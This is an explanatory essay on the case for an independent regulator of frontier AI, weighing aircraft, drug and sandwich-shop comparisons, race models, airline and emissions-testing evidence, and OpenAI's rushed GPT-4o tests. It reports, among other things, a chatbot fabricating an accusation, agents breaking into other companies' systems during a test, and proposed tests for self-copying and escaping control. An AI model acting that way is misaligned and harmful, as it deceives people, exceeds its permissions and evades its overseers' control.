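# Regulating AI Development like Aircraft and Food: The Case for an Independent Safety Regulator

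## The claim that AI should be regulated like aircraft and food

An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of airliner, and a drug company may not sell a new medicine, until a public authority has examined the evidence that it is safe. Health inspectors check restaurants and food shops. Since 2023, some AI researchers, politicians and heads of AI companies have argued that a similar authority should oversee the developers of the most capable AI systems. Some call it an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides which medicines companies may sell. Others compare it to the regulation of sandwich shops, airliners or nuclear power plants.

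The proposed regulation would cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The same general-purpose model can draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is now far behind the frontier. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists four traits that frontier models usually have: they serve many purposes, they cost a great deal to develop, people can use them for harm as well as good, and they pose risks to society as a whole. The threshold for counting as a frontier model is a matter of choice. Earlier American and European proposals set it by the computing power used to train a model. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, would set it by scores on selected tests, as he explained in The Economist's *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*.

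Some of the harms that people fear from AI models have already been reported, and others are hypothetical. In testimony recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, told US senators in 2023 about a chatbot that had accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that did not exist. He also said that another chatbot seemed to have played a part in a user's suicide. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, worries about larger events. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, he gave the historian Nils Gilman some examples: a cyberattack that blacks out a whole country or paralyses its banks and payments for weeks, or an engineered pathogen. AI has caused nothing on the scale of the Chernobyl reactor accident, which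 Russell used as his measure and put at about four thousand deaths and a trillion dollars.

A few terms recur throughout the debate. A regulator is a public body, such as a city health department, with legal power to set or enforce safety rules and to penalise or stop those who break them. A safety standard is a stated level of safety, or a stated procedure, used to judge a product or a firm, such as the load that a ladder must bear. Certification is a formal finding, made before anyone uses a product, that it meets a safety standard, like the approval that a new medicine needs before pharmacies can stock it. In an inspection, an official visits the premises to see how people work, as a health inspector does in a kitchen. An audit is an examination of a firm's records and practices, like the yearly check of a company's accounts. In a third-party audit, the auditor belongs to neither the firm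 nor the government.

### How the comparison spread

The comparison reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when a Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Marcus, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, and IBM chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three specific reforms. Marcus began with "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment", arguing that somebody should look at a product before a company puts it in front of 100 million people. He also wanted an agency that would monitor models after release and could recall them. Later he added that developers should have to make a safety case to get a licence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Marcus wanted developers to show that the benefits outweigh the harms, and he wanted qualified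 outside scientists to review the case.

Altman asked for a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. He cited the United Nations' nuclear agency as a precedent, according to the Associated Press (2023). He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models did not need a licensing agency, but that later ones would, on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

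Montgomery disagreed with both men. She wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules where the risk is highest. Hirono's reply is still one of the better arguments for looking at the model itself. The same tool that writes a joke can produce material for election fraud, so it is hard to see how a rule about uses would separate the two in advance. Senator Lindsey Graham was incredulous that IBM saw no need for an agency. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission.

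Agreement on the principle of regulation did not extend to specific legislation. Nine days after the hearing, Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI rules but would "cease operating" there if it could not, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

Russell testified to the same subcommittee that July and, according to FedScoop's *Billions flooding into private AI creation poses regulatory challenge, lawmakers told* (2023), backed rules that would force companies to recall AI products that break the law. His best-known remark came on 12 September 2023 at the CogX festival in London, where he asked his audience whether they would board a plane that nobody had tested, and added, "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). But that day he proposed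 that governments ban certain behaviours outright, such as a system replicating itself or hacking into other computers, rather than create an FDA or aviation authority for AI. A system that did something banned would come off the market at once, and the developer would pay 10% of its annual revenue.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has since adopted the sandwich comparison. He had already recommended something like an FDA for AI to the Wall Street Journal, in an interview that MIT News summarises without a date. He gave the fullest version of the comparison at Davos in January 2026, reported in EFE's *En EEUU, la inteligencia artificial está menos regulada que un bocadillo*. He said an American shopkeeper cannot sell one sandwich until a health inspector has checked the kitchen, but a shopkeeper who promises to sell only superintelligence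 may go ahead. He repeated the line in July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had broken into other companies' systems during a test. In September he again asked for an "FDA for AI" in an interview with Cirrone (2026), published as *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*.

By then, executives at AI companies were making similar arguments. In October 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that a washing machine and a carton of milk face more safety rules than AI. He asked for independent evaluators, compulsory incident reports and an "emergency brake", according to Reuters' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development a month earlier.

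### Is a sandwich more regulated than AI?

The remark is a joke with a factual claim inside it, and the claim is easy enough to check. Most American states base their rules on the Food Code, a model text that the FDA publishes. The details vary from place to place, but before opening, a sandwich shop typically has to:

- submit the plans of its kitchen and obtain a permit;
- have someone in charge who has passed a food safety examination;
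- pass an inspection.

Street sellers face much the same. In New York a taco cart needs a licence, a food safety course and a Department of Health inspection before its first sale, as the Times Union's *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025) pointed out. Once open, the shop has to:

- keep chilled food at or below 41°F (5°C);
- keep workers with vomiting or diarrhoea away from the food;
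- let inspectors in;
- stop serving if it loses its water supply or the sewage backs up.

Russell was speaking in London, where the rules for opening a food business are looser. A new food business in England registers with the local council 28 days before it opens, the council cannot refuse the registration, and the first inspection often comes after the first sale. Tegmark's example of an inspector at the door is American. But English law does have a rule that is largely about sandwiches. Since 2021, a shop that makes and wraps them on the premises has had to label every ingredient and highlight the allergens.

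In September 2023, the United States had no binding regulation specific to AI, only a White House "blueprint" and promises that several large companies had made to the Biden administration. Britain had a policy paper. China already had rules for generative AI, as Russell acknowledged. He was therefore right about the United States and Britain, if "regulated" means that there are rules written for the product and an official who checks them. He would have been wrong if he had meant that no law applied to AI. Fraud is illegal with or without a chatbot, and American agencies had already issued warnings about voice-cloning scams and AI in hiring. Tegmark overstated the case when he told CNBC, in another interview that MIT News summarises, that AI was the only industry "completely unregulated".

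Three years later, the remark holds only in a narrower sense. It is no longer true without qualification in the European Union, which has a binding AI Act. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but under voluntary agreements. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, found that the United States, state laws aside, had no licensing, no compulsory independent testing and no legal authority to halt a dangerous activity in time. The last claim looks too strong, because in the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department intervened three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5. Gilman describes an order to suspend the model's availability, while The Economist describes a bar on foreigners' access, but both agree that the measure was short-lived. The federal government can evidently interrupt a release,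 but an American AI developer, unlike a sandwich shop, does not need permission beforehand.

The comparison shows an inconsistency, which could be removed either by regulating AI more or by regulating aircraft and food less. The number of rules on a product is also a poor measure of its danger, since kitchens have many rules partly because food poisoning is common and people understand its causes. In *why is ai so unregulated*, the blogger worldspiritsockpuppet suspects a less respectable cause for the gap: AI runs on computers, and regulating the motion of numbers on a computer feels unnatural to most people.

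The sandwich comparison also fits poorly with the airliner and medicine comparisons. Health inspectors approve a kitchen and then monitor how it works, without certifying each new sandwich, whereas the FDA approves each new drug. Tegmark moved between the two models within a minute at Davos, but a regulator that inspects AI companies would do quite different work from one that approves AI models.

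### The argument in five premises

Taken out of its slogans, the argument for an independent regulator runs as follows.

1. Frontier models can seriously harm people outside the transaction, who neither make them nor buy them.
2. Firms that compete with one another spend too little on preventing such harm.
3. Markets, lawsuits and self-policing do not correct this.
4. Independent oversight did correct it in aviation and food.
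5. Whatever made that oversight work can be had for AI at an acceptable cost.

The words "outside the transaction" matter in premise 1. A customer who dislikes a chatbot's mistakes can stop paying for it, which loses the developer money. But if an AI-assisted attack cuts a hospital's power and kills a patient who was never a customer, the developer may lose nothing. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and it is the usual reason for thinking a market will supply too little safety.

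For premise 2, advocates point to the race between developers. Russell told Gilman that the heads of the leading companies are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. Amodei and Hassabis have both said that they would stop if everyone else did. The Straits Times' *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* reports the companies' reply that they take safety seriously and publish detailed information on testing and risks with each new model. Both sides can be right, because a firm may spend a lot on safety and still spend less than it would without rivals.

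Graham told the senators that consumers have three "time-tested" protections against any product: statutes, courts and agencies. This list is useful for assessing premise 3. Many defenders of light regulation rely on the courts. The Common Dreams article answers that liability, insurance and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe. This argument is strong for the worst outcomes but much weaker for the false accusation or the voice-cloning scam, where a court can award damages. Brookings cites the record of social media companies, which wrote their own rules for two decades, as evidence against self-policing.

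Premise 4 requires that regulation itself made a difference, which its defenders often treat as obvious. Russell named aviation as a regulated industry that is safe and still innovates, in The Independent's *UK's lack of AI regulation shows 'complete misunderstanding'*. But flying could have become safer because engines improved, or because airlines lose passengers after a crash. Carpenter and Ezell expressly decline to say whether approval is the best or most efficient system even for medicines.

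Most of the open opposition is to premise 5. At CogX, David van Weel, a NATO official who wanted quick regulation, warned that rules based on today's AI would be obsolete in two years. Alex Younger, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, feared that over-regulated countries would come to depend on China. President Trump gave a similar reason in July 2026 for not wanting to restrict AI companies. Schlott reports in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* that Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who favours some regulation, said he was "terrified" of what happens when politicians try to regulate something that people do not understand.

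A reader can reject the comparison at any of these points and still support regulation. Someone who doubts that the FDA improved drug safety, for example, cannot cite it as evidence for an AI regulator but may still want one on other grounds.

### How far an analogy can carry the argument

Premises 4 and 5 together make an argument from analogy. In such an argument, two things share certain features and one has a certain outcome, so the other probably will too. Its strength depends on whether the shared features are the ones that produce the outcome. For example, after a house burns down, the owner next door has reason to get the wiring checked if the same electrician wired both houses, but no reason to worry just because the houses are the same colour. Similarities and differences between AI and aircraft, however many there are, matter little to the argument unless they bear on why aircraft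 oversight works.

So the useful step is to ask what the oversight depends on. Carpenter and Ezell do this for medicines. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go further. Then they set out the conditions that let it work:

- The regulator can say what the product is. For drugs it is the molecule.
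- It knows which firms are making such products.
- Tests exist that find and measure the main dangers. Researchers know a great deal about liver damage from drugs, for instance, and can put probabilities on it.
- A firm cannot easily hide the fact that it has run a test.
- Nor can it easily develop and sell a product in secret, partly because insurers and doctors stand between the firm and the patient.
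- The number of firms is manageable, and outside professions help to keep them honest.

Carpenter and Ezell think that frontier AI fits several of these conditions poorly. The product is hard to define when other firms modify a model and build on it, and many of the possible harms have no known probability. Russell concedes part of this. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft and hard to define for AI. When Sinha asked him about a moratorium in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, he asked in return whether a tolerable chance of failure is one in a million or one in a trillion if the alternative is human extinction. No existing test of an AI model could establish either figure. This may be why he keeps returning to a short list of forbidden behaviours, which a regulator could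 enforce without first defining safety in general.

Some differences between aircraft and AI strengthen the case for regulation. An aircraft failure can kill the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, but investigators can then stop the rest of the fleet from flying. If an AI failure could spread across many countries before anyone understood it, checking beforehand would matter more than it does for aircraft, though it would also be harder. The analogy therefore has to be tested one feature at a time, starting with competition. Aircraft makers and AI developers both have rivals, but that similarity matters only if competition pushes firms to spend less on safety.

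## When competition makes firms spend less on safety

Competitive pressure on safety is pressure that would disappear if a firm's rivals had to take the same care. Imagine a bakery that checks every batch of flour for metal. The bakery across the street stops checking, so it can open an hour earlier, and it wins the breakfast customers. The first bakery then stops checking too.

Safety can also suffer for reasons other than competition. A baker may not know that flour can contain metal. A bakery with no rivals nearby may rush because its bank wants a loan repaid. Or the manager may be careless. Any of these could leave metal in a loaf, but they call for different remedies. An uninformed baker can learn about the danger, and an owner can replace a careless manager. A firm under competitive pressure may understand the danger but see no way to pay for safety without some assurance that its rivals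 will pay too.

It is hard to test whether competition makes firms spend less on safety, because an accident at a firm with rivals does not show that the rivalry caused it. A fair test has to compare firms that face more competition with similar firms that face less, or follow the same firms as competition changes.

### An example with two firms

The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms compete in a market worth 10, and each must decide whether to test its product before selling it. If both test or both skip testing, they reach the market together and earn 5 each. If only one skips, it gets there first and earns 8, and its rival earns 2. But an untested product also causes more accidents, which on average cost its maker 1 and outsiders 4.

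| | Firm A earns | Firm B earns | Outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A skips, B tests | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| A tests, B skips | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Both skip | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If Firm B tests, Firm A earns 5 by testing and 7 by skipping the tests (8 less 1 for accidents). If B skips, A earns 2 by testing and 4 by skipping (5 less 1). A therefore earns 2 more by skipping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Russell had in mind. The outsiders, who had no part in the decision, lose 8.

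Skipping tests is worth 2 to a firm, so any expected charge above 2 for skipping makes testing the better choice, whatever the rival does. The charge could be a regulator's fine or damages in court. It has to be likely as well as large, because a fine of 10 imposed on one in ten firms that skip is an expected charge of only 1. The charge need not match the harm of 4 to outsiders. If it works, nobody pays it, and each firm earns 5 instead of 4. A firm can therefore sincerely ask for such a rule and still skip its tests until the rule takes effect.

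Without a competitor, a firm with the whole market of 10 would test, because skipping the tests would cost it 1 and win it no customers. But it would consider only its own losses. If the tests cost 2, the firm would skip them, saving 2 and losing 1, and outsiders would still lose 4. Harm to outsiders is therefore a reason to regulate even a monopolist, and competition adds to the problem.

The result depends heavily on the 3 that a firm takes from its rival when it alone skips testing. If it took less than 1, because customers cared little about speed or distrusted an untested product, both firms would test without any charge. The value of speed varies from market to market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research by an international panel of experts, warns that AI developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious rivals.

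### Models of a race to build AI

The best-known model of an AI race dates from 2013, two years before the founding of OpenAI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined a number of teams, n, that all want to build the first truly powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

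c − s

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount, say ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

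s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise they settle at this level, which is a Nash equilibrium: no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With µ set at 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

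The percentages come from an arbitrary value of µ and are not predictions about real laboratories. The important result is that more teams and more enmity both raise the danger. A high µ lowers it, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. When µ is close to 0, the teams take no precautions.

This race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 2, their formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak can compensate only by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, a leader cuts its precautions to stay in front if a rival is close behind, but can be careful if it is far ahead.

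There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, extra teams reduce the danger, because a weak team that gambled is then less likely to win. When µ and enmity are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. But in most cases fewer teams are safer in the model, and the paper suggests encouraging groups to merge. That is in tension with competition law, which restricts mergers between firms.

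The model leaves out customers, courts and the chance to catch up after falling behind. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), three researchers then at OpenAI, suggested that AI development may have no finishing line. It may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which a firm with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Being first may not be an advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The researchers also noted that drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, although they gain a great deal from reaching the market early. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market forces have raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept.

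For AI they looked for conditions under which firms could hold to a standard together, and listed five:

- The developers trust one another.
- All of them gain a lot if all are careful.
- A firm that is careful alone loses little.
- A firm that is careless alone gains little.
- All of them lose a lot if all are careless.

The two firms in the example fare poorly on these conditions. If one firm stops testing, its payoff rises from 5 to 7, while its rival's falls from 5 to 2. If both stop, each loses only 1. A regulator's fine addresses the fourth condition by taking away what a firm gains when it alone skips testing.

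More recent models add time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each advance until they choose to stop for good. A firm that is still advancing risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. At each moment, it compares the rate at which progress raises its profits with the rate at which it risks losing everything. Suppose, with made-up figures, that another year of progress would raise profits by 10%. If the risk of disaster is 3%, each firm carries on whatever its rival does, and the problem is competition. If the risk is 12%, each firm would rather stop if the other stops too, and the problem is coordination.

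If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both will stop by the time the risk outweighs the gain. If each is slow to find out, they may race until disaster is certain. A firm that thinks its rival might never stop also has little reason to stop first, and when trust between the firms is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

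Fudenberg and Koh's result is compatible with the 2013 finding that knowledge is dangerous, because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. Learning how capable a rival is can push a firm to cut corners on safety, while learning that the rival has stopped lets it stop too. A regulator guided by both models would put more effort into verifying that firms keep their promises than into publishing a ranking of their AI models. It would also want firms to stop earlier than they would choose to, since they count a disaster only as lost profit.

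*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that if the winner gains enough by being first, players race as if there were no catastrophe, however large it is. A shared loss does not deter a firm that expects its rival to cause it anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing endangers the racer too and makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not serve even a selfish player. Likewise, in the two-firm example, both firms would test if a firm that skipped testing lost more than 3 from accidents instead of 1.

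Economists also disagree about whether more firms mean less safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds something closer to the opposite among firms that buy a language model from the same provider and build competing products on it. In his model, competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little because others get part of the benefit of its safety work without paying for it, which is a separate problem from racing. A frontier developer resembles the provider when it sells access to its model, and the competing firms when it sells a chatbot to the public.

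All of these models assume that people respond to incentives as the equations predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the race would end. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead. These factors mattered more than a participant's general taste for risk, and those who began with unsafe choices tended to keep making them. The patterns come from exploratory analyses, which are better at suggesting a hypothesis than at confirming it, and a laboratory game has no customers or engineers. Still, they fit the idea that a close rival, and not just a reckless character, makes people cut corners.

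### Airlines after deregulation

Models can show that competition could reduce safety, but evidence on whether it does has to come from industries with longer records than AI. The deregulation of US airlines came close to an experiment. Until 1978, a federal board controlled their fares and routes. Deregulation then allowed price competition and new airlines, and critics expected airlines to spend less on safety. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes one critic, the lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had already harmed safety.

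The accident figures did not support his view. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, compared the accident rates of large US airlines after 1978 with the trend from 1955 to 1977. Rates had been falling before deregulation and kept falling at about the same pace afterward, with no statistically detectable break. Rates in the last four years, 1987 to 1990, were slightly above the trend. Rose also reports estimates by Barnett and Higgins that a passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from one in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to one in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

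Accidents from broken equipment fell fastest after deregulation, whereas they should have become relatively more common if airlines had skimped on maintenance. Oster and Zorn, two other economists in Rose's review, found that established airlines had 54% fewer accidents per million departures in 1979–85 than in 1970–78, and 71% fewer that began with an equipment failure. Another economist, Kennet, studied the maintenance histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the engines went longer between visits to the workshop but were no more likely to shut down, so some of the earlier maintenance was apparently unnecessary.

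New airlines were the main worry. According to Barnett and Higgins, passengers on 19 new jet airlines faced a risk of death of one in 870,000 per flight, compared with one in 11.8 million on established airlines. The new airlines' figure rests on only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline. Most studies that count all accidents, fatal or not, found new airlines no worse than established ones. By one estimate, they had less than half as many accidents per departure.

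Airline deregulation freed fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its safety rules and inspectors. It even tightened the rules for small commuter airlines at about the same time, and their passengers' death rate fell by more than half. The episode therefore shows that an industry with a safety regulator can compete harder without becoming more dangerous, but not whether competition would have been harmless without one. Cheaper fares also saved lives by drawing people out of their cars, a benefit that aircraft accident rates do not measure. Rose found one estimate of that shift implausibly large, but even a shift one-fifth that size would have saved more than 300 lives a year.

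### Do poorer airlines crash more?

An industry-wide average could hide safety problems at the airlines under the most financial strain. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (roughly, profit as a share of sales) in the previous year. Using the earlier margin reduced the risk of mistaking effect for cause, since a crash also hurts profits. She accounted for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign routes, the hazards of flying in Alaska, and changes over time that affected all airlines.

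An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise, and is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the stricter 5% level. The link was larger and clearer when each airline was compared only with itself in better and worse years. That counts against bad management as the whole explanation, because a badly run airline would have had low profits and many accidents throughout.

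The effect was strongest among smaller airlines. The largest showed no clear link between profits and accidents, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or the FAA watched them more closely. Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazards that don't result in an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. Among the largest, higher margins were associated with more reported incidents, although safety-conscious airlines may just report more of them.

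This only partly supports the argument about competition. Competition can lower profits, but so can a recession or a rise in fuel prices. Rose herself said that her results were not an argument for or against economic deregulation.

The link between money and safety may also be nonlinear. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later analysis by Madsen, covering 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. He found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. If he is right, the danger is greatest when a profit target is just within reach and a small saving could determine whether the airline meets it. The temptation to save on safety can come from a firm's own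 budget as easily as from its rivals.

### Emissions tests in New York

Car emissions testing in New York State provides much clearer evidence that competition itself can do harm. The state licenses private garages to carry out the mandatory tests and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and also takes the profitable repair work elsewhere.

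Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages and other sites from 2007 to 2010. For each site they counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. On average, 7% of cars failed. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, so about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times that effect.

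Busy districts might differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as having newer cars. Bennett and colleagues allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, and the effect remained. They then made three further comparisons:

- **Sites without customers to lose.** Some 442 sites tested only the vehicles of a single owner, such as a city or a power company. Rivals nearby made no difference to their pass rates.
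- **Cars that are easy to cheat with.** A mechanic can wipe a car's stored fault codes just before the test. The rules made this trick easier with cars from model year 2000 or earlier. Rivals raised the pass rates of those cars and had almost no effect on newer ones.
- **New garages.** They responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones. About 40% of new garages stopped testing within a year, so they had little time to win customers honestly.

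The first comparison is the most useful here because it separates competition from the other effects of a crowded neighbourhood. New York also regulated the garages. It carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, at least one for each garage, and revoked 66 licences. The cheating continued, presumably because many garages thought the expected penalty was too small to deter them.

Passengers share an airline's interest in avoiding a crash because they are on board. But the driver of a dirty car wants the garage to break the rules, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the two industries. Bennett and colleagues cite similar cases in which customers wanted an inaccurate assessment. Credit ratings rose after a third agency began competing for business from the companies that pay for ratings, and transplant centres facing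 competition exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the queue for a liver.

Competition can also raise quality, including in food. Bennett and colleagues mention a finding that larger markets have more high-quality restaurants per head. But diners can taste that kind of quality, unlike safety lapses such as leaving chicken out of the fridge too long.

### When being safe pays

Many economists would say that the two-firm example leaves out customers. Askell and colleagues agree, and explain what this objection depends on. If customers can find out how safe a product is, and care, they will pay less for a dangerous one or avoid it. A firm that expects to be in business for years will also want to avoid a reputation for accidents, and the lawsuits and new regulations that may follow. The people who run companies also care about more than profit. Assuming that they care only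 about profit is a worst case, and Askell and colleagues warn that this assumption can become true if everyone acts on it.

Rose collected evidence of such penalties from airline crashes. After 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board between 1962 and 1985, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first day of trading, or 1.5% over two days. In another sample, of 34 crashes caused by pilot error, the two-day fall was 2.3%, a loss of about $31 million in 1990 dollars. Higher insurance premiums accounted for between a third and a half of the loss in that sample.

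A crash puts passengers off an aircraft only briefly. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in July 1989, one in three travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it during the first two weeks, but within eight weeks bookings were back to within 10% of normal. Shares in the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, did no worse than the market in the days after the crash.

An earlier DC-10 crash, at Chicago in 1979, had cost the same company about 10% of its value within four days, and a further 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Rose could not tell how much of this loss came from damage to the company's reputation and how much from fear of what the FAA would do. Some of it may therefore have depended on there being a regulator, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on reputation instead of regulation.

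Even so, flying is close to the ideal case for reputation to keep firms careful. A crash is visible and immediate, investigators can usually trace it to an airline or a manufacturer, and most of the victims are customers. The reputational penalty weakens if any of these conditions is missing. If the harm is hidden, nobody complains. If it takes twenty years to appear, the managers responsible will have retired. If nobody can trace it, careful firms share the blame with careless ones. If it falls on outsiders, customers may not mind, as with the garages.

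Competition may well make AI products safer where customers notice a product's mistakes and can stop paying for it, as in Tsoy's model. But customers do not notice other harms. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to assess defendants. Its mistakes hurt the accused, who did not choose it. They also mention a gradual loss of trust in what people read online, which is too diffuse to blame on any one company. Customers often cannot judge a model's safety, and its developer may not be able to either.

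A large disaster is a special case because it would affect customers as well as outsiders, and perhaps the developer's own staff. Even this shared danger may not make everyone careful, because a customer who pays extra for the most carefully tested AI model gets no protection from a pathogen that somebody designed with another one. Airline passengers, by contrast, are safer when they choose a safer airline.

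## Whether AI companies have cut safety work under competition

Nobody knows how much testing a frontier model needs, so the next best standard for judging a company's testing is what the company planned or promised. We would have good evidence that competition had made a company cut its safety work if it did less than it had planned or promised, a rival was gaining on it at the time, and nothing else explained the change better. If the bakery in the earlier example had always spent an hour checking its flour, and cut this to ten minutes in the week when the shop across the street began opening early, we would suspect competition, but much less so if the bakery had just bought a machine that checked flour faster.

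Judging companies by whether they kept their promises misses those that never promised much. A company can also spend too little on safety from the start without ever cutting anything, and premise 2 claims only that companies spend too little.

The leading American developers have made promises that outsiders can check. In 2023 more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing and transparency. Several also wrote safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The original version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop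 it further only if it scored high or below.

### Test periods at OpenAI

OpenAI's new safety testing framework had its first big trial in the spring of 2024, with GPT-4o. Three people familiar with the work told the Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and the testers squeezed the work into one week despite employees' complaints. The company had invited staff to the launch party before testing began. Employees expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that the company had treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

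OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said that a week had been enough to finish them, but that this was "just not the best way to do it". He had foreseen the problem in April and had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed before the model arrived and lined up human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future.

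The testers had less time than they wanted, but the story does not show that they skipped a test, and it does not name a rival. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described safety work being rushed to meet a shipping date. Both remarks point to commercial pressure, but not necessarily to competition, since a company without competitors also has shipping dates.

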